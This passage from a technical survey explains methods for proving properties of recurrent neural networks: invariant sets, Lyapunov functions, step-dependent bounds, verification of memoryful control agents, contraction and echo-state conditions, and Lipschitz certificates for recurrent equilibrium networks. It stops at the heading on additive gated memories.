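Most methods fix a shape in advance and search for an invariant set of that shape. The free box of a tanh network and the interval that protected the one-bit neuron are both boxes. A box in n dimensions can be described with only 2n numbers, but many networks have no useful invariant box. For example, if the memory rotates by 45 degrees without tanh, the corner (r, r) of a square centered on the origin moves to (0, 1.41r), outside the square. The only invariant box under this rotation is the origin.

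A polytope, a region with flat faces, can have as many faces as the proof requires. For the rotating memory, the regular octagon through the square's four corners is invariant because each update moves every corner of the octagon to the next one. To prove that a polytope is invariant, the verifier checks for each face whether any update from inside the polytope can cross it. For a ReLU network, each check is a mixed-integer program that covers one step.

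An ellipsoid is the set of states h with hᵀPh ≤ 1, where P is a symmetric matrix that sets its axes. For a linear memory h_t = A·h_(t−1), the ellipsoid is invariant exactly when hᵀAᵀPAh ≤ hᵀPh for every h, and convex optimisation can search for such a P efficiently. Ellipsoids suit rotations but fit poorly when each entry of h has its own independent limit.

### Growing a set until it stops

A verifier can also let the network determine the set. It collects the reachable sets step by step and stops when a new one adds no states. The collection is then invariant. But this may never happen, as in the one-unit network

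h_t = max(0, 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t), with x_t between −3 and 3

The upper limit on the state starts at 0, and each step halves it and adds 3, giving 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625. The limit approaches 6 but never reaches it, so the set of reachable states keeps growing. The interval from 0 to 6 is still invariant, because 0.5·6 + 3 = 6.

The verifier can instead start from a set that is too large and shrink it by applying the update repeatedly. If the state is known to lie between 0 and 100, five updates lower the upper limit to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9 and then 8.9. Every run is below 9 after five steps and stays there. To prove that the network started at 0 always stays below 10, the verifier only has to check the first few steps separately.

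Zhang and colleagues instead enlarge the set faster than the reachable set grows. Their network has seven ReLU neurons and imitates a decision experiment in which a person watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right. A run has 10 steps of waiting, 50 of moving dots and 50 of responding. The input limits are constant within each phase, so the researchers look for one invariant for the moving-dots phase and another for the response phase.

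One method starts with a polytope and computes all the states that one update can reach from it. If these all lie inside the polytope, it is invariant. If not, the method pushes the polytope's faces outward far enough to enclose the new states and repeats the check. The attempt fails if the polytope grows into the unsafe region. The method then computes the exact set of states reachable from the original polytope in one update and starts a new attempt from that set.

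The question for each of 30 ranges of motion strength was whether the network always chooses the correct direction. With 100 minutes per range, the polytope method with invariants settled 27 ranges, the same method without them settled 23, and exact star sets settled 19. On the three ranges that the method with invariants did not settle, the number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps and the polytope methods ran out of time. Star sets, which do not list faces, settled each of these three ranges in half a second.

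These calculations use rounded numbers, and Zhang and colleagues judge the errors, around 10⁻⁸, to be insignificant. That seems reasonable for 110 steps, but a proof for all time needs more care because the same step repeats without end. If an update can move a state even 10⁻⁸ outside the set, the set is not invariant. A verifier can account for rounding by requiring the updated states to lie inside the set by more than the solver's error. Spacer, a model checker, avoided rounding by using exact arithmetic, but it took over 20 hours on variants of the same question.

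### Bounds that depend on the step number

Jacoby and colleagues search for a limit on each memory value, and the limit may rise with time. For the toy network, the candidate limit on the memory m before step t is α(t − 1), and they have to find the slope α. The claim to prove is again that the output does not reach 16 within five steps.

Instead of copying the network five times, they build a "snapshot" network with no loop. It takes the memory m as an ordinary input and has one extra input for the time t. A solver for feed-forward networks then answers two queries. The invariance query asks whether one update can break the candidate limit:

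−3 ≤ x ≤ 3, t ≥ 1, m ≤ α(t − 1), max(0, m + x) > αt

If no x, m and t satisfy all of this, the limit holds at every step, because the memory starts at 0. The property query asks whether the limit still allows the forbidden output:

−3 ≤ x ≤ 3, 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, m ≤ α(t − 1), max(0, m + x) ≥ 16

If this has no solution either, the claim is proved. A solution to the invariance query means that α is too small, and a solution to the property query means that it is too large. The verifier can therefore find α by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Starting from the range −10 to 10, the search goes as follows:

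| α | Invariance query | Property query | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m = 0 and x = 3 give 3, above the limit of 0 | not needed | raise α |
| 5 | no solution | an output of 23 is possible at t = 5 | lower α |
| 2.5 | m = 0 and x = 3 give 3, above the limit of 2.5 | not needed | raise α |
| 3.75 | no solution | an output of 18 is possible at t = 5 | lower α |
| 3.125 | no solution | no solution, since the output is at most 15.5 | claim proved |

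When a layer has several memory units, their limits depend on one another. In one example from the RnnVerify paper, the limit on the first unit was valid only while the limit on the second was 0. The second limit was wrong, and raising it to 2(t − 1) invalidated the first. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer program to choose starting slopes for all the units in a layer together.

Jacoby and colleagues ran 2,850 robustness queries, over 2 to 20 steps, on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them and left 931 undecided, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. On a smaller network, it answered a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. These results should be treated with caution because Tran and colleagues later found counterexamples to certificates that RnnVerify had issued for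 the small network. The fault is presumably in the program or in how it encodes the queries, since the induction argument is valid.

RnnVerify generally proved fewer queries on longer horizons because its limit on the memory keeps rising over time. The halving network above can reach 3 after its first update, so α must be at least 3. By step 20 the limit is therefore at least 57, although the true value never exceeds 6. The limit eventually passes any fixed threshold, so it can prove that the memory stays within the threshold only for a finite horizon.

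### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, and this number falls at every update. If f(h) is the next state, then

V(f(h)) < V(h)

for every state h in some region except the resting state. For any level c, the states with V at most c therefore form an invariant set, provided that they all lie in the region. One function gives a whole family of nested invariant sets. Under mild conditions, it also proves that the run approaches the resting state, which an invariant set alone does not. For the rotating memory with tanh, V can be the distance from the origin, and the invariant sets are discs.

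If inputs keep disturbing the network, V cannot fall everywhere, because an input can push the state away from rest. The proof then only has to show that V falls wherever it is above some level c, and that no update raises V from c or below to above c.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea for safety. A certificate function replaces a condition on whole trajectories with one that a verifier can check state by state. In a continuous-time system, the verifier only needs to check that the motion does not point outward at the edge of the safe set. A recurrent network updates in discrete steps, so its state can go from well inside the set to outside it in one step. The verifier therefore has to cover every state in the set.

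### What lies between the sample points

An update can lower V at every state a tester samples and still raise it at states in between. Let d(h) = V(f(h)) − V(h) be the change in V over one update, and suppose that a network with one state variable gives d = −0.1 at two grid points 0.01 apart. For d to reach zero even at the midpoint, it would have to change by 0.1 over a distance of 0.005, which takes a slope of at least 20 in magnitude. A proof that the slope of d stays below 20 in magnitude therefore shows that V falls everywhere between the two points.

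More generally, suppose that the slope of d is at most K and that every state in the region is within r of a grid point. Then V falls throughout the region if

d(g) < −K·r at every grid point g

K follows from a bound on the activation function's slope. Suppose V has a slope of at most L and W_h stretches no vector by more than a factor of a. One update of a tanh or ReLU network then stretches differences between hidden states by at most a factor of a, so K is at most L(a + 1).

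This turns a finite list of samples into a proof, but the list grows quickly with the number of hidden units. If K is 2 and d is at most −0.1 at every grid point, r has to be below 0.05. In n dimensions, the corner of a grid cube of side s is s√n/2 from its centre, so covering the box [−1, 1]^n takes about (20√n)^n points. That is 20 for one unit, 800 for two, 2.6 million for four and 100 trillion for eight. If the network also receives inputs, the grid has to cover them too, or the condition must also allow for their effect.

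No grid is fine enough near the resting state, because d approaches zero there. The usual solution is to prove the decrease separately in a small neighbourhood of that state, for instance from a linear approximation of the network with a bound on the approximation error.

### Learning a candidate and repairing it

A second neural network can represent V when no simple formula works. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* describes a loop of training and checking, which it applies to a learned function that represents the reachable sets of a continuous system over a fixed time. For a Lyapunov function, the loop would be:

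1. Train V until the decrease condition holds at randomly sampled states.
2. Ask a solver such as dReal for any state h in the region, at least a small distance δ from rest, with V(f(h)) ≥ V(h).
3. If the solver returns a state, sample more training points near it, train V again and repeat the query.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop.

The query covers the states between the samples, where *CARe* warns that the error may be much higher than the error measured during training. To reduce failed checks, its training also penalises the largest error in each batch and continues until the sampled error consistently stays below 95% of the tolerance.

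The loop may not end, because a repair in one place can create a violation elsewhere and a single query may take too long. If it ends, the proof does not depend on how V was trained. Poor training can waste time, but it cannot produce a false certificate as long as the solver is sound and V(f(h)) in the query matches the network.

### Agents with memory

When a recurrent network controls something, the invariant has to cover the state of the environment as well as the network's hidden state. The earliest method, by Akintunde and colleagues, used no such invariant and checked only a fixed number of steps. Their agent had 16 hidden units and pushed a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. They asked whether the pendulum's angle to the left of vertical could exceed a given limit after a given number of steps. For three steps and a limit of π/70, their tool returned a run in which the agent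 kept pushing left until the pendulum passed the limit.

The running time depended heavily on how the network was unrolled. One version multiplied every observation by the input weights at the start and carried the 16 results forward until the network needed them. The other carried only the observation's two numbers. At eight steps, the first version produced 13,881 constraints and took 240 to 693 seconds, while the second produced 6,181 constraints and took about 0.7 seconds.

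*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) introduced a method for ReLU agents that can prove that a condition C always holds. The method first computes the set of all actions the agent could take at any step while the environment satisfies C. A solver then checks whether any of these actions can lead from any environment state in C to a state outside C. If none can, C holds forever.

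This method is sound, but it can fail to prove true claims. The final check pairs every state with every action, including actions the agent would never choose in that state. For example, suppose C is the condition that a cart stays on its track, and the agent pushes right only when the cart is on the left. The check still considers a push to the right at the right-hand end, which could move the cart off the track. Hosseini and Lomuscio report no experiments with this method.

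Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend this work to several agents and to linear temporal logic, a language for claims such as "always", "eventually" and "until". To prove an "always" claim over an unlimited horizon, they look for an invariant, both by collecting reachable sets until they stop growing and by shrinking the set of all states. To refute an "eventually" claim over an unlimited horizon, they look for a lasso, a run that misses the goal and returns to exactly the same environment state and hidden state as at an earlier step, so it can repeat that loop forever.

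For each query, the verifier first computes cheap bounds on every neuron. If these don't settle the question, it solves a mixed-integer program, using the bounds to fix every ReLU whose input can have only one sign. Hosseini and colleagues compared this with the two earlier methods on a simulated lunar lander, whose controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units. The claim was that the lander's tilt would be below π/30 after a given number of steps. The times are in seconds, with a limit of 10,000:

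| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) | Hosseini and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timed out | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The researchers describe the gain over the 2023 method as around an order of magnitude at longer horizons. But at ten steps, which is a short flight for a lander, the gain was a factor of 3.5 to 4 for the three tilt limits they tried.

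Invariants worked better for some agents that balance a pole on a cart, where the claim was that the pole's angle stays within a limit and the cart stays near the centre forever. The verifier proved this claim for a controller with two layers of 16 units, at every limit tried, in at most about 12 seconds. It found violations within about three seconds for a controller with a single layer of 16 units. Claims that something eventually happens were harder to check. Queries about pendulum-swinging controllers with 20 units, or two layers of 10, took between 2,156 and 8,626 seconds to check whether the pendulum would swing upright, and three of the eight timed out.

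All these simulated environments involve trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. Their proofs therefore apply only to the approximated environments, unless the approximations enclose the original behaviour.

### When the proof fails

The solver may report a violation that the network cannot produce. For example, p never exceeds 0.0142 in the rotating memory with tanh when it runs from its actual starting states, but the set of all states with p at most 0.0142 is not invariant. The solver can return the state p = 0, q = −1, which is in the set and gives p = 0.61 at the next step, even though the memory never reaches that state. Such a violation shows that the proposed set is not invariant, but the bound on p may still be true. Adding a suitable limit on q, as the disc does, completes the proof.

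Only a complete run from an allowed starting state refutes the claim, so Hosseini and colleagues report "unknown" rather than "false" when a violation appears only in their quickly computed bounds.

Sometimes the search shows that no set of the chosen shape works. Either the shape is too simple or the claim is false, but the user can't tell which. The 931 queries that RnnVerify left undecided are of this kind. A richer shape may settle some of them, though it makes the queries harder, and a targeted search may refute others.

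A timeout gives even less information about whether a bound holds. For a cart controller with one layer of 32 units, Hosseini and colleagues report proving in 41 seconds that the pole's angle always stays within π/40. The same tool timed out on the looser limits π/30 and π/10, although the proof for π/40 implies both.

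## Bounds on sensitivity and forgetting

An invariant set limits where the state can go, but two runs inside it can stay apart forever, for example when they store different values of a bit. Sensitivity and forgetting involve comparing two runs, so proofs about them track the difference between the runs rather than the state of one run.

### Two runs that approach each other

Let ‖W_h‖ be the largest factor by which the recurrent weights can stretch a vector. Mathematicians call it the spectral norm, or the largest singular value. Run the network twice with the same inputs, from the states h_0 and h′_0. The inputs and biases cancel, so the pre-activations of the two runs differ by W_h(h_(t−1) − h′_(t−1)). An activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 cannot enlarge a difference, and therefore

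‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖ · ‖h_(t−1) − h′_(t−1)‖

If a = ‖W_h‖ is less than 1, the network is contracting, meaning that the difference between two hidden states after t steps is at most a^t times their initial difference.

Now let the inputs of the two runs differ too, by at most δ at each step. Every update can add up to ‖W_x‖δ to the difference, and the next updates shrink what earlier ones added. Summing the series gives

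‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ a^t ‖h_0 − h′_0‖ + δ‖W_x‖/(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and ‖W_x‖ = 1, at most about 0.5% of the initial difference remains after 50 steps, and an input disturbance moves the state by at most 10 times the disturbance's size. The single linear memory discussed earlier, h_t = 0.9·h_(t−1) + x_t, reaches both limits. In a larger network the limits are usually loose, because to reach them the difference between states would have to lie in the direction that W_h stretches most at every step.

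The factor of 10 is for a disturbance that stays at full size forever. The Lipschitz constant defined earlier instead measures the starting state and the whole input sequence by a single Euclidean length. For the state after T steps, the same argument bounds this constant by

√( a^(2T) + ‖W_x‖²(1 − a^(2T))/(1 − a²) )

which approaches 2.3 in the example. The two figures are compatible, since a disturbance of size δ at each of 100 steps has a Euclidean length of 10δ.

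The condition is easier to meet for sigmoid units. Their slope never exceeds ¼, so the two runs approach each other whenever ‖W_h‖ is below 4.

### Weighing the entries of the state

The norm test rejects many networks that forget. Suppose the first of two tanh units receives 0.5·h_1 + 2·h_2 and the second receives 0.5·h_2. Then ‖W_h‖ is 2.12, since a difference in the second unit can double when it reaches the first. But the first unit does not feed back into the second, so the difference soon fades.

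A proof can account for this by counting differences in the second unit four times as heavily. Measured this way, each update multiplies a difference by at most 0.81. In the original units, the difference after t steps is at most 4·0.81^t times the initial difference, where the factor of 4 allows for the temporary growth. After 50 steps, this bound is about 0.01% of the initial difference.

In general, the solver looks for a positive weight p_i for each unit such that

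W_hᵀ P W_h − P is negative definite

where P is the diagonal matrix of these weights. The weighted sum of squared differences is then a Lyapunov function for the pair of runs. P has to be diagonal because each activation function may shrink its own entry by a different amount. With products of different entries in the sum, shrinking one entry could increase the total.

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks*, prove a slightly more general version. Some entries of the state may be linear, for instance when the network stores past inputs, and P may contain products of those entries. Their condition guarantees incremental input-to-state stability, which means that

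‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h′_0‖, t) + γ(largest input difference)

for all starting states and all input sequences. The function β falls to zero as t grows, and γ is zero when the inputs are equal. The norm-based bound is a special case in which β is geometric and γ is proportional to the input difference.

Control engineers want this property because it lets them estimate a state they cannot measure. They run a copy of the network on the same inputs from any starting state, and the copy's state approaches the original's.

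### Echo states and the spectral radius

An echo state network is a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. In *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger (2001) explains that this approach works only if the network's state depends on the input history alone. A network has the echo state property if any two runs with the same infinite past of inputs must be in the same state now.

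The property requires forgetting but doesn't specify how fast it must happen. A single unit that updates as h_t = tanh(h_(t−1)) has this property, but a state that starts at 1 is still about 0.17 after 50 steps because the decay slows near zero.

Jaeger proved that tanh networks have echo states if ‖W_h‖ is below 1 and that, when zero is an allowed input, they lack echo states if the spectral radius of W_h exceeds 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, and it determines whether a linear network's state fades in the long run. It never exceeds ‖W_h‖ and is often much smaller, so many networks meet neither condition. Jaeger reported that every standard sigmoid-type network he had tried with a spectral radius below 1 had echo states, and many users then treated this as a rule.

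Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, give a counterexample with two units and no input:

p_t = tanh(10·q_(t−1))

q_t = tanh(1.1·q_(t−1) − 0.012·p_(t−1))

The spectral radius is 0.977, so without tanh every run would decay to zero. With tanh, the network can settle at zero, at p = 0.999 and q = 0.438, or at those same values with the signs reversed, depending on where it starts.

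The cause is saturation. Unit q amplifies itself by a factor of 1.1, and only negative feedback from p limits its growth. In the linear network, p grows to ten times q, so the feedback grows too. Since tanh limits p to 1, the feedback cannot exceed 0.012, which is too weak to stop q from growing. A bounded activation function can therefore make a stable linear network unstable by limiting the feedback that stabilized it.

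The diagonal condition from the previous section rules out such cases because it covers every combination of slopes between 0 and 1. Yildiz and colleagues prove that it guarantees the echo state property for any input. They also derive from it a simple way to construct such networks by drawing non-negative random weights, scaling them until the spectral radius is below 1, and then changing the signs of any of them. The counterexample fails this test because its spectral radius is 1.2 when all the weights are positive. The condition cannot be loosened much. *State-space systems as dynamic generative models* (2024) describes two-unit networks that lack the echo state property even though their norm, after the best possible reweighting, is arbitrarily close to 1.

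Sampled tests suggest that counterexamples are uncommon among large random networks. *The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the echo state property* bases the conclusion in its title on large-scale experiments with zero input and zero bias. This evidence may be enough for someone who draws a large network at random and can check its behaviour afterwards, but it does not certify a particular network. Yildiz and colleagues show how to embed their two-unit counterexample in a network of any size while keeping the spectral radius below 1.

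A theorem about random networks can also guarantee less than it seems to. *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2014) discusses a high-probability contraction result and notes that it does not extend to all pairs of states at all times, which would be a much stronger claim.

With non-zero inputs, a spectral radius below 1 isn't necessary either, as *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) also notes. For example, the unit h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1) + 1) has a spectral radius of 2, but every run converges to about 0.995. The constant input pushes the unit into the flat part of tanh, where differences between runs shrink.

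The standard definition covers every allowed input sequence, including very improbable ones. If each input is a random number between −2 and 2, a sequence of zeros is allowed but has probability zero. That sequence alone rules out the property when the spectral radius exceeds 1. Yildiz and colleagues therefore propose a second definition that requires forgetting only with probability one under a given input process. This definition matches practice better, but they note that it is much harder to analyse. It also would not protect against an adversary who chooses the inputs.

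### One inequality for each neuron

A verifier could bound the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices. This bound is usually far too high, because it assumes that each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, a tighter method for feed-forward networks that analyzes all the layers together.

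Compare two runs, and let Δv be the difference between a neuron's pre-activations and Δs the difference between its outputs. If the slope is between 0 and 1, Δs lies between 0 and Δv, so

Δs(Δv − Δs) ≥ 0

This quadratic inequality replaces the activation function. The verifier multiplies each neuron's inequality by a number λ_i ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and adds them up. Let Δu be the difference between the two inputs and Δy the difference between the outputs. The verifier then looks for multipliers and a number ρ such that

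‖Δy‖² − ρ‖Δu‖² + 2 Σ λ_i Δs_i(Δv_i − Δs_i) ≤ 0

for all possible values of the differences, including values that no actual pair of runs could produce. For an actual pair, the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖² can be at most ρ‖Δu‖². The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ.

Every Δv_i is a weighted sum of other differences, so the left-hand side is a quadratic expression zᵀ(M + Q)z in one long vector z. M contains the output weights and ρ, and Q contains the other weights and the multipliers. The expression is never positive exactly when M + Q has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ that satisfies this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently at moderate sizes.

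Take the network y = φ(x + b_1) − φ(x + b_2). Each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the product of norms is 2. With both multipliers and ρ set to 1, the left-hand side of the condition simplifies to

−(Δx − Δs_1 − Δs_2)²

which is never positive, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This is exact for ReLU with b_1 = 0 and b_2 = −5, where y rises as fast as x between 0 and 5. If the two biases are equal, y is always 0, but the certified constant is still 1, because the biases don't appear in the condition.

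The 2019 paper also proposed inequalities for pairs of neurons that share an activation function. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, caution that multipliers for repeated activation functions are not valid for comparing two runs, because two neurons may be on different parts of the curve. A pairwise inequality would be

(Δs_1 − Δs_2)(Δv_1 − Δv_2 − Δs_1 + Δs_2) ≥ 0

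Suppose one ReLU's pre-activation moves from 1 to 2 and another's moves from −2 to −1. Then Δv is 1 for both neurons, but Δs is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the product is −1. In the example with biases 0 and −5, this inequality would give a certified Lipschitz constant of 0, although the true constant is 1. The method is sound with one multiplier per neuron.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer adapted the method to recurrent networks by unrolling them. Their vector z contains the differences in the inputs at each of the N steps and in the hidden states from h_0 to h_N. Each hidden state is the output of one step and part of the pre-activation at the next. With m inputs and n hidden units, z has mN + n(N + 1) entries, which is 2,320 for 3 inputs, 20 units and 100 steps.

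One such program bounds only the last output. To cover every output, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve a separate program for each length from 1 to N and take the largest result. Comparing the whole output sequence with the whole input sequence would take only one step, but it can hide a sensitive output. Suppose the inputs at two steps change by 4 and 3, and the outputs by 5 and 0. Both sequences change by 5 in Euclidean norm, a ratio of 1. But the first output depends only on the first input, so its ratio is 5/4.

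### The tank-level networks

Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested their bound on a simulation of three water tanks, each draining into the next. The network receives the three inflows and predicts the three water levels. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 steps, used 70% for training and the rest for validation, and trained 100 tanh networks.

These networks were trained to be stable. The loss function penalized values of ‖W_h‖ above 1, and training stopped only once ‖W_h‖ was below 1. The simplest certificate therefore applies to all 100 networks, and each has a finite Lipschitz bound that doesn't depend on the horizon.

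For every length from 1 to 100, they compared the certified bound with two kinds of test:

- **Random sampling.** They drew 10 million input sequences with entries between −1 and 1, added a small random disturbance to each, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change.
- **Targeted search.** They optimised both the input and the disturbance by gradient ascent from five random starting points.

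For sequences of length 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the result of the search. The gap grew with sequence length and levelled off at about 30%. These figures come from averages over the 100 networks, so the gap for an individual network may have been larger or smaller.

All the estimates fell over roughly the first ten steps and then stayed level. An error in the starting state still affects the output on short sequences, but its effect has faded on longer ones. The norm-based formula behaves the same way when the input weights are small. With a = 0.9 and ‖W_x‖ = 0.3, its value falls from 0.95 at one step to 0.69 on long sequences.

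Random sampling always gave lower values than the search, and it fell further behind as the sequences got longer. Hamelbeck and Schiffer explain that the worst inputs are a small part of a space that grows with every step. A second reason is probably that a random disturbance is spread over the whole sequence, so at length 100 only about a tenth of its squared size falls within the last ten steps, where it can still affect the output. This alone would cut the measured ratio to about a third of its value at length 10. A tester who relied on random sampling could wrongly conclude that these networks become less sensitive on long sequences.

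Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% gap to approximations that compound from step to step, not to a weak search. One of their plots gives this some support, because it shows that the worst pair of input sequences the search found at length 100 are identical until near the end. Finding such a pair should not be much harder at length 100 than at length 20. Still, five restarts cannot rule out a worse pair that the search missed.

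The certified bound holds for inputs of any size. Limiting inputs to between −1 and 1 improved it by 1.1% on average, with improvements of 0.8% for sequence lengths up to 10 and 1.3% for lengths above 50.

The study does not establish how tight the bound is for networks trained without the stability penalty. It also does not compare the semidefinite bound with the norm-based one, which needs much less computation. That comparison would have shown how much the extra computation improves the bound on these networks.

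### Guarantees built into the weights

A penalty during training encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it, so Hamelbeck and Schiffer had to check ‖W_h‖ before they stopped. Revay and colleagues instead designed a network that is contracting for every setting of its parameters. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) updates as

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b

w_t = φ(C h_(t−1) + D w_t + E x_t + b′)

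The vector w_t holds the neurons' outputs and appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network must solve the equation for w_t. In a simpler version, each neuron reads only from neurons earlier in a fixed order, so the network can compute their outputs one after another.

The proof of contraction uses a Lyapunov function for the difference between two runs and the same slope inequality for each neuron. It shows that the network is contracting if a matrix H, built from the weights and the multipliers, is positive definite. This condition also ensures that the equation for w_t has exactly one solution, according to the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021).

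Checking the condition after every training step would be slow for a large network. Revay and colleagues reverse the calculation:

1. Choose any matrix X.
2. Compute H = XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. This H is positive definite whatever X is.
3. Read the weights of the network from the blocks of H.

Training adjusts X and a few other unrestricted parameters by ordinary gradient descent, and the network is contracting throughout training. For a single linear unit, the equivalent would be to train a number θ and use θ/√(1 + θ²) as the recurrent weight, which always lies between −1 and 1.

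A similar construction guarantees that the Lipschitz constant from the input sequence to the output sequence stays below a chosen limit. Revay and colleagues tested it on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet, with a shaker on one wing and three accelerometers. Their networks had about 118,000 parameters. For each one, they searched for the most damaging disturbance by gradient ascent. The results for the simpler version were as follows, with the error given as a percentage of the size of the measured signal:

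| Guaranteed limit | Largest value found | Limit ÷ value found | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 1.14 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 1.14 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 1.09 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 1.34 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 1.65 | 17.2% |
| none (contracting only) | 91.0 | – | 16.2% |

Under the strict limits, the true constant must be within about 14% of the guarantee. The wider gap at a limit of 100 may be only weak evidence that the proof is loose, because training did not require a constant that high. Even the network trained without a limit reached only 91.

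A strict limit reduced accuracy, and the error in the first row was nearly double that in the last. But guaranteeing contraction alone seems to have had little effect on accuracy. With loose limits, RENs had slightly lower test errors than an LSTM of similar size. They were typically about a tenth as sensitive as an ordinary recurrent network on this task, and about a hundredth as sensitive on a second one.

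These limits assume that both runs start in the same state, whereas Hamelbeck and Schiffer's bound also covers errors in the starting state.

Contraction also helps with estimating hidden quantities. In another experiment, Revay and colleagues simulated a chemical reaction along a line, with a state of 51 values, and trained a REN to estimate all 51 from one measurement at the midpoint. The simulation started at 1 everywhere and the estimate at 0. The estimate quickly approached the true state, but a second copy of the simulation that also started at 0 did not. If every one-step prediction is accurate to within e and the contraction rate is α, the final error is at most 2e/(1 − α) times a constant that depends on the Lyapunov function.

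A designer can also choose the rate of forgetting. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) includes this rate, which is at most 1, in the matrix condition. A rate close to 1 lets the network keep information longer, but the network still eventually forgets it.

### What a contracting network cannot store

A globally contracting network cannot hold a bit indefinitely. Suppose it starts in one state to store a 0 and in another to store a 1. If both runs receive the same inputs, the difference between their states shrinks geometrically and eventually falls below any given level of noise. The same applies to a bit that arrives as an input, because the two runs receive the same inputs from the next step on.

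A recurrent network with ‖W_h‖ below 1 can hold a bit for a limited time, but holding it longer requires a larger ‖W_h‖, which loosens the bound on sensitivity. Suppose the two states representing the bit start 2 apart and an output layer can tell them apart until the difference falls below 0.01. The norm-based bound allows the bit to last up to 50 steps when ‖W_h‖ = 0.9, 527 steps at 0.99, and about 5,300 at 0.999. If ‖W_x‖ is 1, the limit on how much the network magnifies a lasting disturbance rises from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000.

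A network with permanent memory needs a local certificate, which proves contraction only within a set of states that the network cannot leave. For example, the one-bit neuron from the discussion of sampled tests, h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1) + u_t), has a recurrent weight of 2, so it fails the norm test. No other global test could succeed either, because the neuron has two resting states.

If the disturbances are at most 0.4 in size, the interval from 0.873 to 1 is invariant. The slope of tanh is at most 0.238 there, and multiplying by the weight of 2 gives 0.475. The gap between two runs that start in the interval and receive the same disturbances therefore shrinks to at most 0.475 of its size at each step. If their disturbances differ by up to δ, the states end up no more than 0.45δ apart. The same holds for the mirror-image interval from −1 to −0.873, so a state that starts in either interval always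 keeps its sign, while the effect of small errors in it fades.

The local certificate weakens as the disturbances grow. When they reach the limit of 0.533, the invariant interval starts at 0.707, where the factor is exactly 1.

Stronger inputs can make the same neuron contract globally. Jaeger used this effect to show that a network without echo states can gain them when its inputs stay within a suitable range. If every input is between 3 and 4, the pre-activation is at least 1 from any state between −1 and 1. The slope is then at most 0.42, so each step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 0.84. These inputs erase the stored bit, so a proof that the neuron keeps the bit has to exclude them.

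If a network's memory stores a continuous quantity, any small change to the stored value produces another valid value. Even a local certificate can therefore prove contraction only in the directions that don't store the value.

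## Gated memories and state-space models

A gated network can keep a value for many steps and then replace it, because its gates change with the input. A plain tanh network has a free box because tanh is applied to the whole new state. A gated network applies bounded functions to parts of the update, and whether it has a free box depends on where they are applied. The table compares three designs for one entry of the memory. In it, z, f and i are gates, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1, and g is a candidate value, which a tanh keeps between −1 and 1.

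| Network | New value of the entry | Limit on its size |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, minimal gated unit | (1 − z)·h + z·g | 1, if it starts within that limit |
| Chaos-free network | f·tanh(h) + i·g | 2, from any start |
| LSTM memory cell | f·c + i·g | none without a limit on f |

### Memories that average

A GRU replaces each entry of its state with a weighted average of the old value and the candidate. A weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1, so the box [−1, 1]^n is invariant for all weights and for inputs of any size.

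A plain tanh network enters its box after one update from any starting state, but a GRU may take much longer. If its update gate z is 0.01 at every step, a state entry that starts at 5 can still be near 2.46 after 100 steps. Proofs about GRUs therefore usually assume that the state starts inside the box, for instance at zero.

In *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) prove the same invariant for the minimal gated unit, a simplified GRU with one fewer gate and two-thirds of the parameters. The unit's designers call z the forget gate, although a large z makes the network write more, whereas a large forget gate in an LSTM makes it keep more.

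A verifier that uses interval arithmetic can miss this invariant because the gate appears twice in the formula. If z lies between 0.1 and 0.9, interval arithmetic lets z and 1 − z both be 0.9, so for a state of size at most 1 it bounds the next state's size by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The smallest box it can prove invariant this way is [−9, 9]. A verifier that treats both occurrences of z as the same variable proves [−1, 1], because the extremes occur at the ends of z's range.

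### Memories that add

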